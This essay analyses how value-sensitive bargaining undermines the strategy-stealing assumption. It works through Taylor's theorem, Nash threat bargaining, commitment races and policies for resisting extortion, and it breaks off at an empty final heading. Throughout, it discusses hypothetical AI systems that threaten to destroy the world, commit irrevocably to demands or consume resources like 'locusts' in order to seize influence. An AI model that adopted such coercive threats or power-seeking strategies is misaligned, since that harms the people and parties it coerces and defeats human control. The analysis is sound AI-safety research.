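# Value-sensitive bargaining as a limit on the strategy-stealing assumption

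## The strategy-stealing assumption and its bargaining exception

The strategy-stealing assumption is the premise, in AI safety research, that people with aligned AI (AI that tries to do what its users want) can match whatever an unaligned AI does to gain power over the long-run future. If this is true, people who start with most of the world's resources would keep most of the say over what eventually happens. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined the assumption in September 2019, in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, and listed eleven ways it could fail. The seventh is value-sensitive bargaining. The outcome of a bargain depends on what the parties want as well as what they own, so a small group willing to threaten destruction might win a share that a large group could not win by making the same threat.

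The name comes from an older argument about board games. If the second player at a game like tic-tac-toe had a sure way to win, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that plan. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such plan. Christiano uses the term more loosely, for many competitors who do not take turns, and he relies on a theorem by Jessica Taylor about dividing a fixed prize.

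### Taylor's theorem

Taylor's setting is a symmetric unit-sum game. Each of n players picks an action from the same menu, and player i receives a share sᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ) of the prize. This share may depend on everyone's actions and on x, a fact about the world that the players do not know when they choose. "Unit-sum" means that the shares are never negative and always add up to one. "Symmetric" means that if two players swap actions, they swap shares, and everyone else's share stays the same.

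Players can form coalitions. A coalition's policy is a probability distribution over joint actions, so its members can roll shared dice and fit their moves together. The theorem concerns a coalition with at least (k−1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above one. If that coalition knows the policies of everyone outside it, it has a policy of its own that yields an expected share of at least (k−1)/k, whatever x turns out to be. The proof is short:

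1. Treat everyone outside the coalition as one opposing team of m players. Since the coalition has at least (k−1)/k of all players, m is at most n/k.
2. The coalition therefore has at least (k−1)m members. It splits them into k−1 teams of m. Any players left over take some arbitrary fixed action.
3. Each of these teams draws its actions from the opponents' own policy, independently of the other teams.
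4. There are now k teams of the same size playing the same policy. By symmetry each has the same expected share; call it v.
5. The shares add up to one and the leftover players cannot have less than nothing, so kv is at most 1, and v is at most 1/k.
6. The coalition has everything the opposing team does not, which is 1 − v, or at least (k−1)/k.

A world split 99 to 1 corresponds to k = 100. With 1,000 players, an unaligned AI controls ten and humans control 990. The humans form 99 teams of ten, and each team copies the policy of the AI's ten players. Each of the 100 teams expects 1% of the prize, so the humans together expect 99%. The humans don't need to know x or understand why the AI's policy works, because if the AI makes a lucky bet about x, all 99 human teams make the same bet.

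The theorem guarantees a coalition a minimum share, which is smaller than the coalition's proportion of the players when the numbers don't divide evenly. In one example, five players each pick red or blue, and those who pick the less popular colour split the prize equally (all five split it if they all pick the same). Two players team up and always pick one red and one blue. The other three do best by splitting two to one, which leaves two winners, one from each group, with half the prize each. The three make up three-fifths of the players but get only half the prize, which is exactly what the theorem guarantees for k = 2. The 99-to-1 case has no such gap because the numbers divide evenly.

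A harder limitation, which Taylor herself noted, is that the actions that gain resources in real life depend on the actor's situation. A landlocked actor, for example, gains little by copying a rival that owns a port. The "actions" in the theorem therefore have to mean something like ways of turning one's situation into a plan, and it is not obvious how to infer these from a rival's behaviour.

### What Christiano assumes

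Christiano starts from the same 99-to-1 world and asks whether humans can expect at least 99% of the universe's resources to go to things humans like. By Taylor's reasoning, they can if they form 99 groups that each acquire influence as effectively as the AI does. This condition holds under the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence.

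"Flexible" means that the humans can decide later what to do with the influence. They need this because they do not yet know what they want in the long run, whereas an AI that only wants paperclips already does. The humans therefore cannot copy the AI's plan exactly. Instead of paperclips, they have to end up with money, territory or computing power that they can still put to any use. The assumption includes the claim that they can always adapt the plan in this way with little loss, which the theorem does not cover.

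In Christiano's argument for the strategy-stealing assumption, the long-term outcome depends on which outcomes are physically achievable and how much weight different preferences carry in choosing among them. He argues that people today can do little about the first, because it depends mostly on distant stars, and colonizing space some decades sooner makes little difference to processes that run over millions of millennia. So, extinction aside, present decisions matter mainly by shifting the weights. Much of that weight comes from resources, and gathering resources looks easy to copy, because an aligned AI can use the same methods as an unaligned one on behalf of different owners.

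He admits that other kinds of strategy are harder to copy. Working mainly with people who share one's values works better the more such people there are, so a majority can copy this strategy from a minority but not the reverse. A parliament with obscure rules might allow manoeuvres that favour one set of values and that rival factions cannot imitate. Those factions can at best keep the option of setting up a different parliament. He also expects groups with diverse preferences to eventually approach efficient outcomes, meaning ones that nobody could change to everyone's benefit, but notes that bargaining failures might prevent this.

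Christiano concedes that he has no clean argument for the assumption. He treats it as a plausible default unless there are too many known failures, and concludes that it "isn't really true" but is close enough to act on while studying where it fails. In the comments under the post, Wei Dai objected that the word "assumption" made Christiano sound as if he were asserting a proposition, when the idea seemed to be that people should work to make it true. Christiano replied that he meant something one assumes for the sake of an argument, for example to show that a given alignment scheme would turn out acceptably if strategy-stealing held. On that reading, such an argument would need repair wherever one of the eleven failures occurs.

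### A threat the majority cannot copy

The seventh failure concerns how powerful agents would share a universe. Christiano thinks they probably will not each take a part and do as they please with it. They may trade, fight destructively, or end up in an arrangement nobody has anticipated. They may also have what he calls meddling preferences, where one party cares what another does with its own part. In many of these cases the outcome depends on a complicated bargaining game, and it is unclear whether a majority can steal a minority's strategy in such a game.

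In his example, 99% of the agents in a world hold value X and 1% hold value Y. The Y-agents may be able to threaten to destroy the world unless the two sides split it evenly. He writes that the X-agents "have no way to copy such a strategy", and that this could also happen over the short term. He doesn't model why the Y-agents would demand half or estimate how likely the threat is to work. He has no strong view on how severe the problem is, though he "could imagine it being a big deal".

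A threat here is a declared intention to make things worse for another party unless it concedes something it would otherwise have kept. For the X-agents, the concession is 49 percentage points of the world. An executed threat is one that the threatener carries out after the target refuses. In this case, that would leave both the X-agents and the Y-agents with nothing, so the X-agents have an obvious reason to suspect a bluff.

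The Y-agents can answer the suspicion with a credible commitment, which binds their future actions in a way that others can verify and therefore believe. Such commitments are central to Anthony DiGiovanni's (2026) account of how advanced AI systems might bargain, *A high-level model of AI bargaining*. He uses "bargaining" for any attempt to resolve a dispute over resources, from litigation to talks on norms for settling space. In his model, each party reports what it demands and what it will do if the talks fail. Before the talks begin, each may also bind itself, for example by committing never to accept less than half. To be credible, a commitment only has to convince the agents it is supposed to influence, so the Y-agents would need some way to show the X-agents in advance that refusal will bring destruction.

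Humans have few ways to do this, but AI systems may have more. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, gives the example of an AI that deploys subagents bound to instructions that other parties can audit. The group also describes how this can go wrong when two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, and each can verify the other's move only after a delay. By the time they check, both have committed to demands that add up to 120%, and the binding that makes their threats believable also prevents them from backing down.

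### Where the proof fails

Taylor's game has no outcome in which the world is destroyed, because the shares add up to one whatever the players do. Letting the total fall below one fixes this, and only the last step of the proof changes. The k teams still have equal expected shares, and the opposing team still gets at most 1/k. But because part of the prize may be gone, the majority now gets at least (k−1)/k of whatever is left, instead of one minus the opponents' share.

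With k = 100, copying still secures the X-agents 99% of whatever value remains, but that value may be zero. Suppose each of the 99 X-teams copied the Y-agents exactly and threatened to destroy the world unless it received half. At most two of the 100 demands could be met, and if every team meant its threat, the expected total value would be zero. The X-agents could save the world by giving in, but then they would no longer be copying, and they would hold only 50%. Neither course gets them the 99% of the world they would expect under the strategy-stealing assumption. They could also make the threat as a single bloc, but they would then be risking a world that is almost entirely theirs to gain the last 1%. How the stakes on each side affect the terms of a deal is a question for bargaining theory.

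A separate weakness of the symmetry condition is that it covers only shares of resources. Two teams with equal shares can differ in how much they would mind losing everything, or in how much they care what the other does. This matters even when nobody can destroy anything and the shares always add up to one. Suppose the Y-agents threaten to fill their own 1% with something the X-agents find abhorrent unless the X-agents give them resources. The X-agents could return the threat only if there were something the Y-agents abhorred as much, and there may be no such thing. Ordinary trade has a mild form of the same asymmetry, since a party that barely cares whether a deal goes through can hold out for better terms than one that badly wants it.

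### Three failures that look similar

Three other entries on Christiano's list also favor ruthless actors or disadvantage vulnerable ones, and are easy to confuse with value-sensitive bargaining.

The closest is Christiano's fourth, human fragility. Aligned AI may want to keep humans alive, partly because humans like being alive and partly because they have to survive to work out what they want and tell their AI. An AI that cares only about paperclips could exploit this by threatening to release an engineered plague or wreck the ecosystems people depend on. Christiano thinks it would be workable, though very unpopular, to put people into some kind of storage and revive them later, and he points out that machines also depend on fragile infrastructure. The paperclip AI's threat relies on the vulnerability of human bodies, whereas the Y-agents' threat against the world would be exactly as strong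 if the X-agents and Y-agents were all software with perfect backups.

Christiano's eleventh possible failure is that people care about things besides long-run influence. If humans spend a tenth of their resources on the long-run future and an AI with 1% of all resources spends everything on it, the AI accounts for about 9% of that spending (1 part against 9.9). Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage, which a majority might undo by taxing savers. He takes preferences about how one acquires resources more seriously. He thinks strong preferences of this kind probably do violate strategy-stealing, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone unscrupulous. In these cases the majority has an equivalent strategy but declines to use it. The X-agents' blackmail, by contrast, might fail even if they had no scruples about using it.

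The eighth failure is recklessness. Someone who does not care whether the world survives can use productive but dangerous technologies that more careful people avoid, and can pull ahead without threatening anyone or asking for concessions. Christiano doubts that this matters much, because causing extinction on purpose seems far easier than causing it by accident, although he notes that this depends on technology and could change. He also counts as reckless any commitment that is game-theoretically useful but risks sacrificing part of the universe, so recklessness overlaps with the bargaining failure. A Y-agent that binds itself to destroy the world if refused is using a gamble to bargain, and an X-agent would hate to take that gamble.

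## Bargaining models: how values change the split

Economists usually model a bargain using its disagreement point, the pair of payoffs the parties would get if talks failed. In this model, Christiano's two camps act as single parties, X with 99% of the world and Y with 1%. Each party's payoff runs from 0, for a world that contains nothing it values, to 1, for a world used entirely as it likes. If each keeps what it has when talks fail, the disagreement point is (0.99, 0.01), with X's payoff first.

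The standard rule for the terms of a deal comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). Nash imagined two highly rational people who are equally skilled at bargaining and know each other's preferences. He required that no other available deal be better for both, that parties in symmetric positions get equal payoffs, and that removing options they would not have chosen make no difference. He also required that the answer not depend on the units in which anyone measures utility. The only rule that meets these conditions is to pick the deal that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over the disagreement point.

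The rule becomes very simple if utility is linear (twice the resources are worth twice as much) and the parties can transfer it by handing over resources. Write dX and dY for the disagreement payoffs. If X gets u from a total of 1, Y gets 1 − u, and the product of their gains is (u − dX)(1 − u − dY). The two gains have a fixed sum, so their product is largest when they are equal:

u = (1 + dX − dY)/2

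Each party gets its disagreement payoff plus half of whatever the deal saves. If the disagreement payoffs are (0.99, 0.01), the deal saves nothing, so X gets 0.99, the same share as under the strategy-stealing assumption.

Failed talks can also lead to a fight. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein uses a standard model in which the winner of a war takes everything except the fraction d that the fighting destroys. A side with a chance p of winning therefore expects p(1 − d). If X had a 99% chance of winning a war that destroyed a fifth of everything, the disagreement point would be (0.792, 0.008). Nash's formula would then give X 0.892 and Y 0.108. Y's share would be almost ten percentage points higher than its 1% chance of winning, because the parties split what peace preserves equally, even though X would have borne nearly all the expected losses. As d approaches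 1, each side's share approaches half.

### Choosing the threats first

Nash's 1950 model leaves out threats, since neither party can affect the other's well-being without its consent. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extends the model to include them. As Kalai and Kalai (2011) explain in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, each party in this version first chooses what it will do if there is no agreement. These choices fix the disagreement point, and the parties then apply the 1950 solution. X's share rises with dX − dY, so X picks the threat that maximizes this difference and Y picks the one that minimizes it.

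If Y threatens to destroy everything, the disagreement point moves to (0, 0) and X gets 0.5. This is the even split in Christiano's example, so Nash's model gives one reason for Y to demand half. Y could do even better by threatening to spend everything it has on something X hates so much that the world as a whole would be as bad for X as owning all of it would be good. That moves the disagreement point to (−1, 0) and leaves X with nothing.

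| If talks fail | Disagreement point | X gets | Y gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each keeps what it has | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Y destroys everything | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X destroys everything | (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X destroys only Y's holding | (0.99, 0) | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Y creates something X hates | (−1, 0) | 0 | 1 |

X can threaten to destroy everything as easily as Y can, but it would lose by doing so. If carrying out a threat would make the target lose h and the threatener lose c, making the threat gains the threatener (h − c)/2. When Y threatens to destroy the world, h is 0.99 and c is 0.01, so Y gains 0.49. When X makes the same threat, h and c swap, and X loses 0.49. If Y has already made the threat, X gains nothing by repeating it, because the disagreement point is at (0, 0) either way. X's best option in the table is to threaten to destroy Y's holding at no loss to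 itself, which gains X half a percentage point.

### How likely a threat has to be to work

Nash's parties always reach a deal, so nobody in his model has to carry out a threat. Suppose instead that X might refuse to give up half, and that Y will destroy the world if X refuses. Y gains 0.49 if X concedes and loses 0.01 if X refuses, so Y gains on average from making the threat if the chance that X concedes is above 2% (0.01 divided by 0.5).

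If X makes the same threat to get Y's 0.01, it stands to gain 0.01 and lose 0.99, so it needs Y to be more than 99% likely to concede. That is unlikely, because Y would end up with nothing whether it conceded or the world ended, and so has no reason to concede. If X asked for only half of Y's holding, Y would have something to protect, but X would need Y to be about 99.5% likely to concede.

Y's low threshold means that it can gain in expectation from a threat that will probably fail. With a 3% chance of a concession, Y's expected payoff rises from 0.01 to 0.015, but the world ends 97% of the time. The thresholds don't measure how likely X is to concede, which depends on how believable the threat is and on whether X has a policy of refusing.

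### Unequal stakes and different values

Y's threat to destroy the world works because Y has little to lose. It doesn't depend on a difference in what the parties want from their resources, since both have linear utility and get nothing from a destroyed world. If X and Y swapped holdings, X would have the advantage. If each held half the world, the threat would move the disagreement point from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0), but the split would stay even.

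Y's threat to create something X hates would still work after this change. With equal holdings, it would move the disagreement point to (−1, 0) and give Y everything. Even if X could make a similar threat, the two threats together would move the disagreement point to (−1, −1) and lead to an even split, which would not help a party that started with 99%.

Values do affect the threat of destruction, because they determine how much each group has at stake. In Taylor's proof, the majority splits into 99 X-teams that each own as much as Y. Shared values make these teams a majority and also increase each team's stake in the world's survival. If each team values what the other 98 do with their resources, it would lose 0.99 in a destroyed world, although it owns only 0.01. If each cared only about its own holding, any of them could make the threat on the same terms as Y.

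### When threats do not bind

All of this depends on the parties being able to commit to their threats. At a seminar on the work that won Nash the Nobel prize, the economist John Harsanyi explained that Nash's cooperative games allow enforceable agreements and "irrevocable threats", whereas players in non-cooperative games cannot bind themselves in this way (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994, *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*).

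Without a binding commitment, Y can still choose after X refuses whether to destroy the world and get 0 or back down and keep 0.01. If Y cares only about its own payoff, it will back down, and X, knowing this, refuses. Harsanyi also described how Reinhard Selten tightened Nash's idea of equilibrium to exclude plans with irrational steps. Selten's concept, subgame-perfect equilibrium, requires a plan to remain a party's best choice at every point where that party might have to act, and Y's threat doesn't meet this requirement.

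However, it fails by only 0.01. If Y got nothing from the world as it stands, it would lose nothing by destroying it. A little spite would make destruction attractive. Suppose Y counts each unit of X's payoff as a loss of s units to itself. After a refusal, backing down is worth 0.01 − 0.99s to Y, which is worse than an empty world once s is above 1/99, or about 0.01. X would destroy the world to hurt Y only if its own s were above 99. So in a bargain without binding commitments, indifference to destruction and spite help a bargainer, and a majority that likes the world can't acquire them without ceasing to like it.

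A small stake also means that Y loses less by proving it is serious. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on s-risks.org, notes that a threatener can sometimes show commitment by carrying out part of the threat. If Y destroyed a tenth of everything, it would lose 0.001 and X would lose 0.099.

X still has to judge whether Y means the threat, a problem that doesn't arise in Nash's model because his parties know each other's preferences. If X thinks the chance that Y will follow through is below about 49.5%, refusing has a higher expected payoff than giving up half. But if X refuses and Y does follow through, the world ends. According to Goldstein, real conflicts turn violent even when a deal would be better for both sides mainly because the sides disagree about who would win or can't trust each other to keep to the terms. Nash's model contains neither problem, so it can show which way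 a threat pushes the terms and by how much, but not how often talks fail.

### Values matter without threats

Suppose that X and Y can share a new resource, worth 1, but only if they work together. Neither makes threats, and without a deal there is no resource, so the disagreement point is (0, 0). If both had linear utility, they would split the resource evenly. Suppose instead that X's utility is the square root of its share x, while Y's stays linear. Nash's rule then maximises √x · (1 − x), which gives X one-third and Y two-thirds. A quarter of the resource is already worth half as much to X as the whole, so X has more reason to settle than to hold out for a larger share.

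A party with such preferences is risk-averse. X values a guaranteed quarter of the resource as much as a coin toss for all of it. Alvin Roth in 1979, and Richard Kihlstrom, Roth and David Schmeidler in 1981, first formally stated the general result that a party does better in Nash bargaining against a more risk-averse opponent.

Later work found exceptions to the link between risk aversion and weak bargaining. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, showed that risk aversion can help a party when a deal might leave it worse off than no deal, because the other side has to compensate it for the gamble. Martin Osborne found that, in a model where the parties don't fully know each other's preferences, a party may even want to seem more risk-averse than it is. Rausser and Simon (2016) call the link "highly fragile", because it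 can vanish when one party is more risk-averse than the other in almost, but not quite, all respects. The one-third result therefore illustrates a possible disadvantage for X, not a general law.

A majority may lose out if its members have modest wants. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) gives the example of egoists who mainly want one immortal copy of themselves and gain little from owning more galaxies. He argues that compromise appeals to them more because a deal insures them against getting nothing. Under Nash's rule, wanting that insurance can also get them worse terms. In the 99-to-1 world, X loses nothing this way as long as the disagreement point stays at (0.99, 0.01), because there is no surplus to divide. But if Y threatens to destroy everything, an X with square-root utility keeps only a third of the world, instead of the half it would keep with linear utility.

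Differences in values can also help both sides. Tomasik imagines a struggle for control between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists, who want to reduce the suffering in them. The ecologists have an 80% chance of winning and the welfarists have a 20% chance. The ecologists care more about some species than others, so there are compromises that give each side much of what it wants. On Tomasik's assumptions about which compromises are possible, Nash's rule gives the ecologists about 88% of the value of total victory and the welfarists about 34%.

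In another of his examples, a paperclip maximiser has twice the power of a staple maximiser, so a simple power-weighted compromise would give staples a third of the resources. Staples can be designed to hold paperclips, but not the reverse. The staple maximiser can therefore offer to use this design in return for more than a third. Suppose each unit of staples can hold half a unit of paperclips without using extra resources. With the (2/3, 1/3) split as the fallback, Nash's rule gives staples half the resources, and the paperclip maximiser gets 0.75 units of paperclips instead of the 0.67 it would get without the offer. Christiano's assumption fails here in the narrow sense that the stronger party can't copy the weaker party's strategy, though it still gains from the deal.

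### Could a different rule protect the majority?

Alternatives to Nash's bargaining rule include the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which drops his condition about removing unchosen options, and the egalitarian solution, which maximises the smaller of the two gains. But Kalai and Kalai point out that all the major solutions coincide when the parties can make side payments in a currency they both value linearly. Kalai and Kalai split any game into a contest, in which one side's gain is the other's loss, and a team game, in which both get the same payoff. Each party receives its value from the contest plus its value from the best outcome of the team game. In the 99-to-1 world, the contest is worth 0.49 to X and −0.49 to Y if nobody destroys anything, and zero to both otherwise. Y therefore destroys everything in the contest. The best team outcome is worth 0.5 to each, so the split is even again.

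So protecting X requires a different disagreement point. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, proposes one. Diffractor objects that Kalai and Kalai's solution rewards people for inventing ways to hurt each other, even if they never use them. For example, if one party acquires a way to harm the other at no cost to itself, and the other would pay $1,000 to avoid that harm, the first party can demand $500 for not inflicting it.

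Kalai and Kalai derive their solution from five conditions, and Diffractor would drop the condition that gaining an option can never reduce a party's payoff. In the game of chicken, where two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses, a driver whose car never had a steering wheel does well, because any sensible opponent swerves. If the car had a wheel, the opponent could reasonably expect that driver to swerve some of the time too. By the same logic, X might make concessions to a Y that could not avoid destroying the world, but owe nothing to a Y that could choose not to.

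Under Diffractor's proposal, the parties' fallback plans must form an equilibrium, meaning each plan is the best response to the other if talks fail. The payoffs from these plans are the disagreement point, and the parties split the surplus over it equally. If only Y can destroy the world, its best response is to keep its 0.01, so the disagreement point stays at (0.99, 0.01) and X gets 0.99.

Diffractor presents this as a partial answer to an open question. One problem the post raises appears when both parties can destroy the world. If X is going to destroy it anyway, Y loses nothing by doing the same, and vice versa, so mutual destruction is also an equilibrium. Diffractor prefers correlated equilibria, in which the parties can coordinate using a shared random signal, but these include every mixture of peace and mutual destruction. Depending on the mixture, X gets anything from 0.5 to 0.99.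 One could exclude mutual destruction here because neither party ever does better by destroying the world than by leaving it alone, but Diffractor has no general principle for choosing among equilibria.

With more than two parties, it is also unclear what a coalition could get on its own, because that depends on whether everyone else unites against it or acts separately. Tomasik cites three older proposals for dividing gains among several parties whose utility is not transferable, and they can all give different answers.

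The proposal also offers no protection against a Y that is truly spiteful, because destroying the world would then be its honest best response. A commenter on the post pointed out that parties would have an extra incentive to change their preferences before bargaining, but did not consider this a strong objection because the scheme doesn't reward honest reporting anyway. The commenter also questioned the treatment of chicken, arguing that a driver with a steering wheel can still adopt a policy of going straight if bargaining fails, and may benefit if this makes the other driver give way.

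X also can't impose Diffractor's rule by itself. Y gets 0.5 if its threat sets the disagreement point and 0.01 if it doesn't, so Y has a strong incentive to reject the rule and to commit to its threat before they agree on a rule.

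## Arguments about threats: who makes them and whether a majority can resist

Nash's model assumes that Y can bind itself to its threat. But X could also bind itself, by committing never to pay. If Y learned of this before binding itself, it would do better to keep its 0.01 and make no threat. The result may therefore depend on who commits first. Daniel Kokotajlo's *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019) argues that this could push agents into a commitment race, where each commits too early because it gains by committing before the others.

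### Commitment races

Kokotajlo's argument is about agents he calls consequentialists, in the narrow sense that they choose only by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about, even if someone's malice produced them. He calls such agents bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They are also cowards, because if another agent has already bound itself to do terrible damage unless they give in, they will do so as the best option left.

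Concern for their reputation usually keeps consequentialists from giving in to threats. A consequentialist won't give a schoolyard bully its lunch money, for example, if that would invite more bullying later. But high enough stakes can outweigh this concern, and X would be risking the whole world by refusing once.

Among such agents, the first to commit has a large advantage. In the game of chicken, the first driver to throw out the steering wheel wins. A potential victim can also win, by committing to refuse before anyone threatens it. "First" here means before learning what the others have done, not earlier in time, because an agent gives way to the commitments it already knows about. The agents would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each does better by committing sooner. If two agents commit without knowing about each other's commitments, they can end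 up in a conflict where neither can back down, like two drivers who have both thrown out their steering wheels.

In Kokotajlo's main example, neither side means to be the aggressor. Two AIs think briefly about game theory, and each modifies itself to resist and heavily punish bullies. One regards any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other sets the limit at the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war.

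The two standards can be close. In the earlier case of a new resource shared between a party with square-root utility and one with linear utility, Nash's rule gives them one-third and two-thirds, while Kalai–Smorodinsky gives them about 38% and 62%. If each insists on the standard that favours it, their demands exceed the resource by only about 5%, but each sees the other as the bully.

Kokotajlo considered the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He replied that an AI can commit itself much more easily than a person can, by altering its own code, and that some AIs may be harder to retaliate against. He wasn't certain that the problem is big, and he didn't claim that disastrous commitments are the default. But he thought bargaining might matter even more than giving AI the right values, because if an AI with human values got into fights with other value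 systems, people might wish they had built a paperclip maximiser instead.

### The cost of gathering resources first

Strategy-stealing involves gathering resources now and deciding later what to do with them. In a comment under *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Wei Dai suggested that this order may be a mistake because people may have to make some highly consequential decisions using little computation. He cited commitment races as part of the reason. If he is right, Christiano's assumption could hold, and humans could match an unaligned AI's gains in resources but still get much less of what they want.

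Lukas Finnveden replied that most computation is harmless, and that only learning things relevant to bargaining matters. He was discussing acausal bargaining, in which parties that cannot communicate reach terms by reasoning about each other. Designing a better cooling system for computers should not weaken a party's bargaining position, but thinking about agents in other worlds and how to bargain with them might weaken it a lot. He speculated that even ordinary bargaining with AIs on Earth might teach an AI something relevant. People could respond by making the AI that competes for them refuse to bargain with other worlds, and by committing in advance to replace it with a naive AI that had learned nothing from the competition.

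That might preserve humanity's position towards distant civilizations. It would help less against a Y in the same world as X, because Y can threaten X while they are still competing, and X has to respond then.

### Which values lose

An agent's willingness to threaten may also vary with its values. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill examine whether groups with different moral views could reach a very good future through trade, and worry that threats could undermine this. In their example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her resources. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed.

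Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people who hold the correct moral view may be less likely to threaten others. Those people could then lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. Carrying out threats could do further damage, because many moral views give more weight to bad things than to good ones, and bad things may also take fewer resources to produce. Suppose 1% of all resources go into carrying out threats, and each unit does 100 times as much harm there as it does good elsewhere. The harm then cancels all the good done with the other 99%. If the ratio is ten to one, the world loses about a tenth of its value.

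Moorhouse and MacAskill find that most of the moral views they consider are sensitive to executed threats, and they recommend trying hard to prevent such threats even if this requires some sacrifice. They say they have not looked into the subject deeply, and their suggestion about who loses to extortion is a conjecture. Little has been published on threats, partly because learning about them can make people more likely to use them.

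The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised a similar concern in a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?* A paperclip maximiser may be willing to lie, cheat and steal when agents with good values are not. The most competitive strategy might also involve suffering or tyranny, which would deter good agents but not their rivals. However, some moral constraints could help in bargaining. Kokotajlo's consequentialists give in because they ignore how a threat came about. A majority that refused on principle to reward blackmail would be harder to extort, although it would suffer more if it faced someone already bound to carry out a threat.

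Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that he thinks people often confuse. In a negative-sum dynamic, such as an arms race, competition leaves everyone worse off than some available alternative. Everyone then has a reason to coordinate, and he is optimistic that better technology will help them do so. In a failure of strategy-stealing, competition puts good values at a disadvantage, even if it wastes nothing. His main example is "locusts", agents that only want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible, and might burn a galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. A paperclip maximiser would gladly agree to ban such waste, but locusts would refuse because they want to burn resources.

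Y's threat can lead to either problem. If Y carries it out, both sides are worse off than they would be under the original 99-to-1 split or an even one. If X concedes, Y gains exactly what X loses, so no alternative is better for both and they have nothing to coordinate on. Better coordination could therefore prevent destruction without restoring any of X's lost share. If Y is spiteful enough to prefer an empty world to the original split, X has to give something up in any deal that both prefer to destruction.

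### Stopping the minority by force

Christiano argues in the conclusion of *The strategy-stealing assumption* that a majority doesn't have to copy a minority's bad behaviour because it can stop it. X has 99 times Y's resources and would lose 0.49 of the world by conceding half of it, so any reliable protection that takes less than that is worthwhile. But Y only needs the means to destroy the world, not the strength to win a fight, so X has to act before Y acquires those means, wherever Y might do so.

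A commenter on Carlsmith's talk gave the extreme example of vacuum decay, a hypothetical event in which empty space collapses into a lower-energy state, destroying everything the collapse reaches. If a group with few resources could trigger it, the majority would need to police or prevent such attempts everywhere. A race to launch space probes could make this harder to arrange in time. The commenter put the chance that defenders have the advantage in space at perhaps 80%, but an advantage in ordinary warfare would not protect against vacuum decay.

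Near-perfect policing may not be enough either. If X watches 1,000 settlements, and each independently has a 99.9% chance of never producing such a weapon, the chance that none ever produces one is about 37%.

Carlsmith fears what this kind of control could become. It might include limits on space colonization, reproduction and technology, and bans on creating certain kinds of agents. He warns that people who support top-down control tend to imagine their favourite version of it but might get a totalitarian or stagnant one. He still concludes that the best futures probably require a good deal of constraint on competition, at least against locusts.

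Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that the parties would all accept a legal system that reliably prevented destructive threats, or that such a system would be stable. Y has a reason to object, because the system would take away its chance to gain another 49% of the world. If Y expects enforcement to begin, it also has a reason to make its threat before then.

### Refusing, or giving in just rarely enough

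Instead of disarming Y, X could commit to refusing every threat, but if Y has already bound itself, refusal ends the world.

*How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* describes a gentler policy, which it credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. The target of an unfair demand accepts it with a probability just low enough that the demander would do better on average by making a fair offer. Suppose one player proposes how to split $10, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. If the proposer tries to keep $6 instead of a fair $5, the other player accepts slightly less than five times in six. The proposer then averages slightly less than the $5 from a fair split.

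The same rule works in the game of chicken. Suppose a driver who commits to going straight gets 5 if the other swerves and −100 if they crash, while the fair payoff is 2. The other driver can keep the aggressor's average just below 2 by swerving 97% of the time. They then crash only 3% of the time, whereas a driver who never gave in to a committed opponent would crash every time.

The rule is much harsher in the 99-to-1 world. Y gains by threatening if X is more than 2% likely to concede, so to deter Y, X can concede at most 2% of the time. If Y has already committed itself, the world ends 98% of the time, and X's expected share is 0.01, compared with 0.5 if it conceded. A small chance of a crash is enough to deter an aggressor in chicken because it has a lot to lose, but Y has almost nothing to lose, so X can deter it only by making destruction nearly certain.

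Whether this is worthwhile for X depends on how likely Y is to be committed regardless of X's policy. Call this probability a, and suppose that Y otherwise threatens only if it pays. Under the 2% rule, X's expected share is

0.99(1 − a) + 0.01a

If X always concedes, every Y threatens and X gets 0.5. The 2% rule therefore gives X a higher expected share whenever a is below one half. If a is 10%, X expects about 0.89, but accepts a nearly 10% chance that the world ends. A risk-averse X would be less willing to take this gamble. With square-root utility, for example, it prefers the rule only if a is below about 29%.

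Y could also bluff. If it demands half but backs down when X refuses, it still has its 0.01. A 2% chance of a concession then raises Y's expected share to almost 0.02, which makes the threat worthwhile after all. One commenter on the post found a similar weakness in the $10 game. A proposer who asks for $9, gets it half the time, and otherwise falls back on an even split averages $7. If X can tell which threats Y could still withdraw, it can avoid this problem by never giving in to them.

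The rule also assumes that the parties have roughly similar ideas of what is fair. In the $10 game, their ideas differ by a dollar. But X may think that 99 to 1 is fair because it matches what each side owns, while Y may point to the even split that Nash's model gives once threats are allowed. Another commenter argued that the rule wastes little if ideas of fairness are within a reasonable range, but that in complicated real situations it could be almost as bad as never giving in, as it is with a 2% acceptance rate.

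A third commenter raised the deeper objection that X and Y face the same choice. Each wants a policy that doesn't depend on the other's, so that the other will adapt to it. The commenter thought that cooperation among potential targets might make a world without threats more likely, but also saw factors that might make it less likely.

### Whether advanced AI would solve the problem

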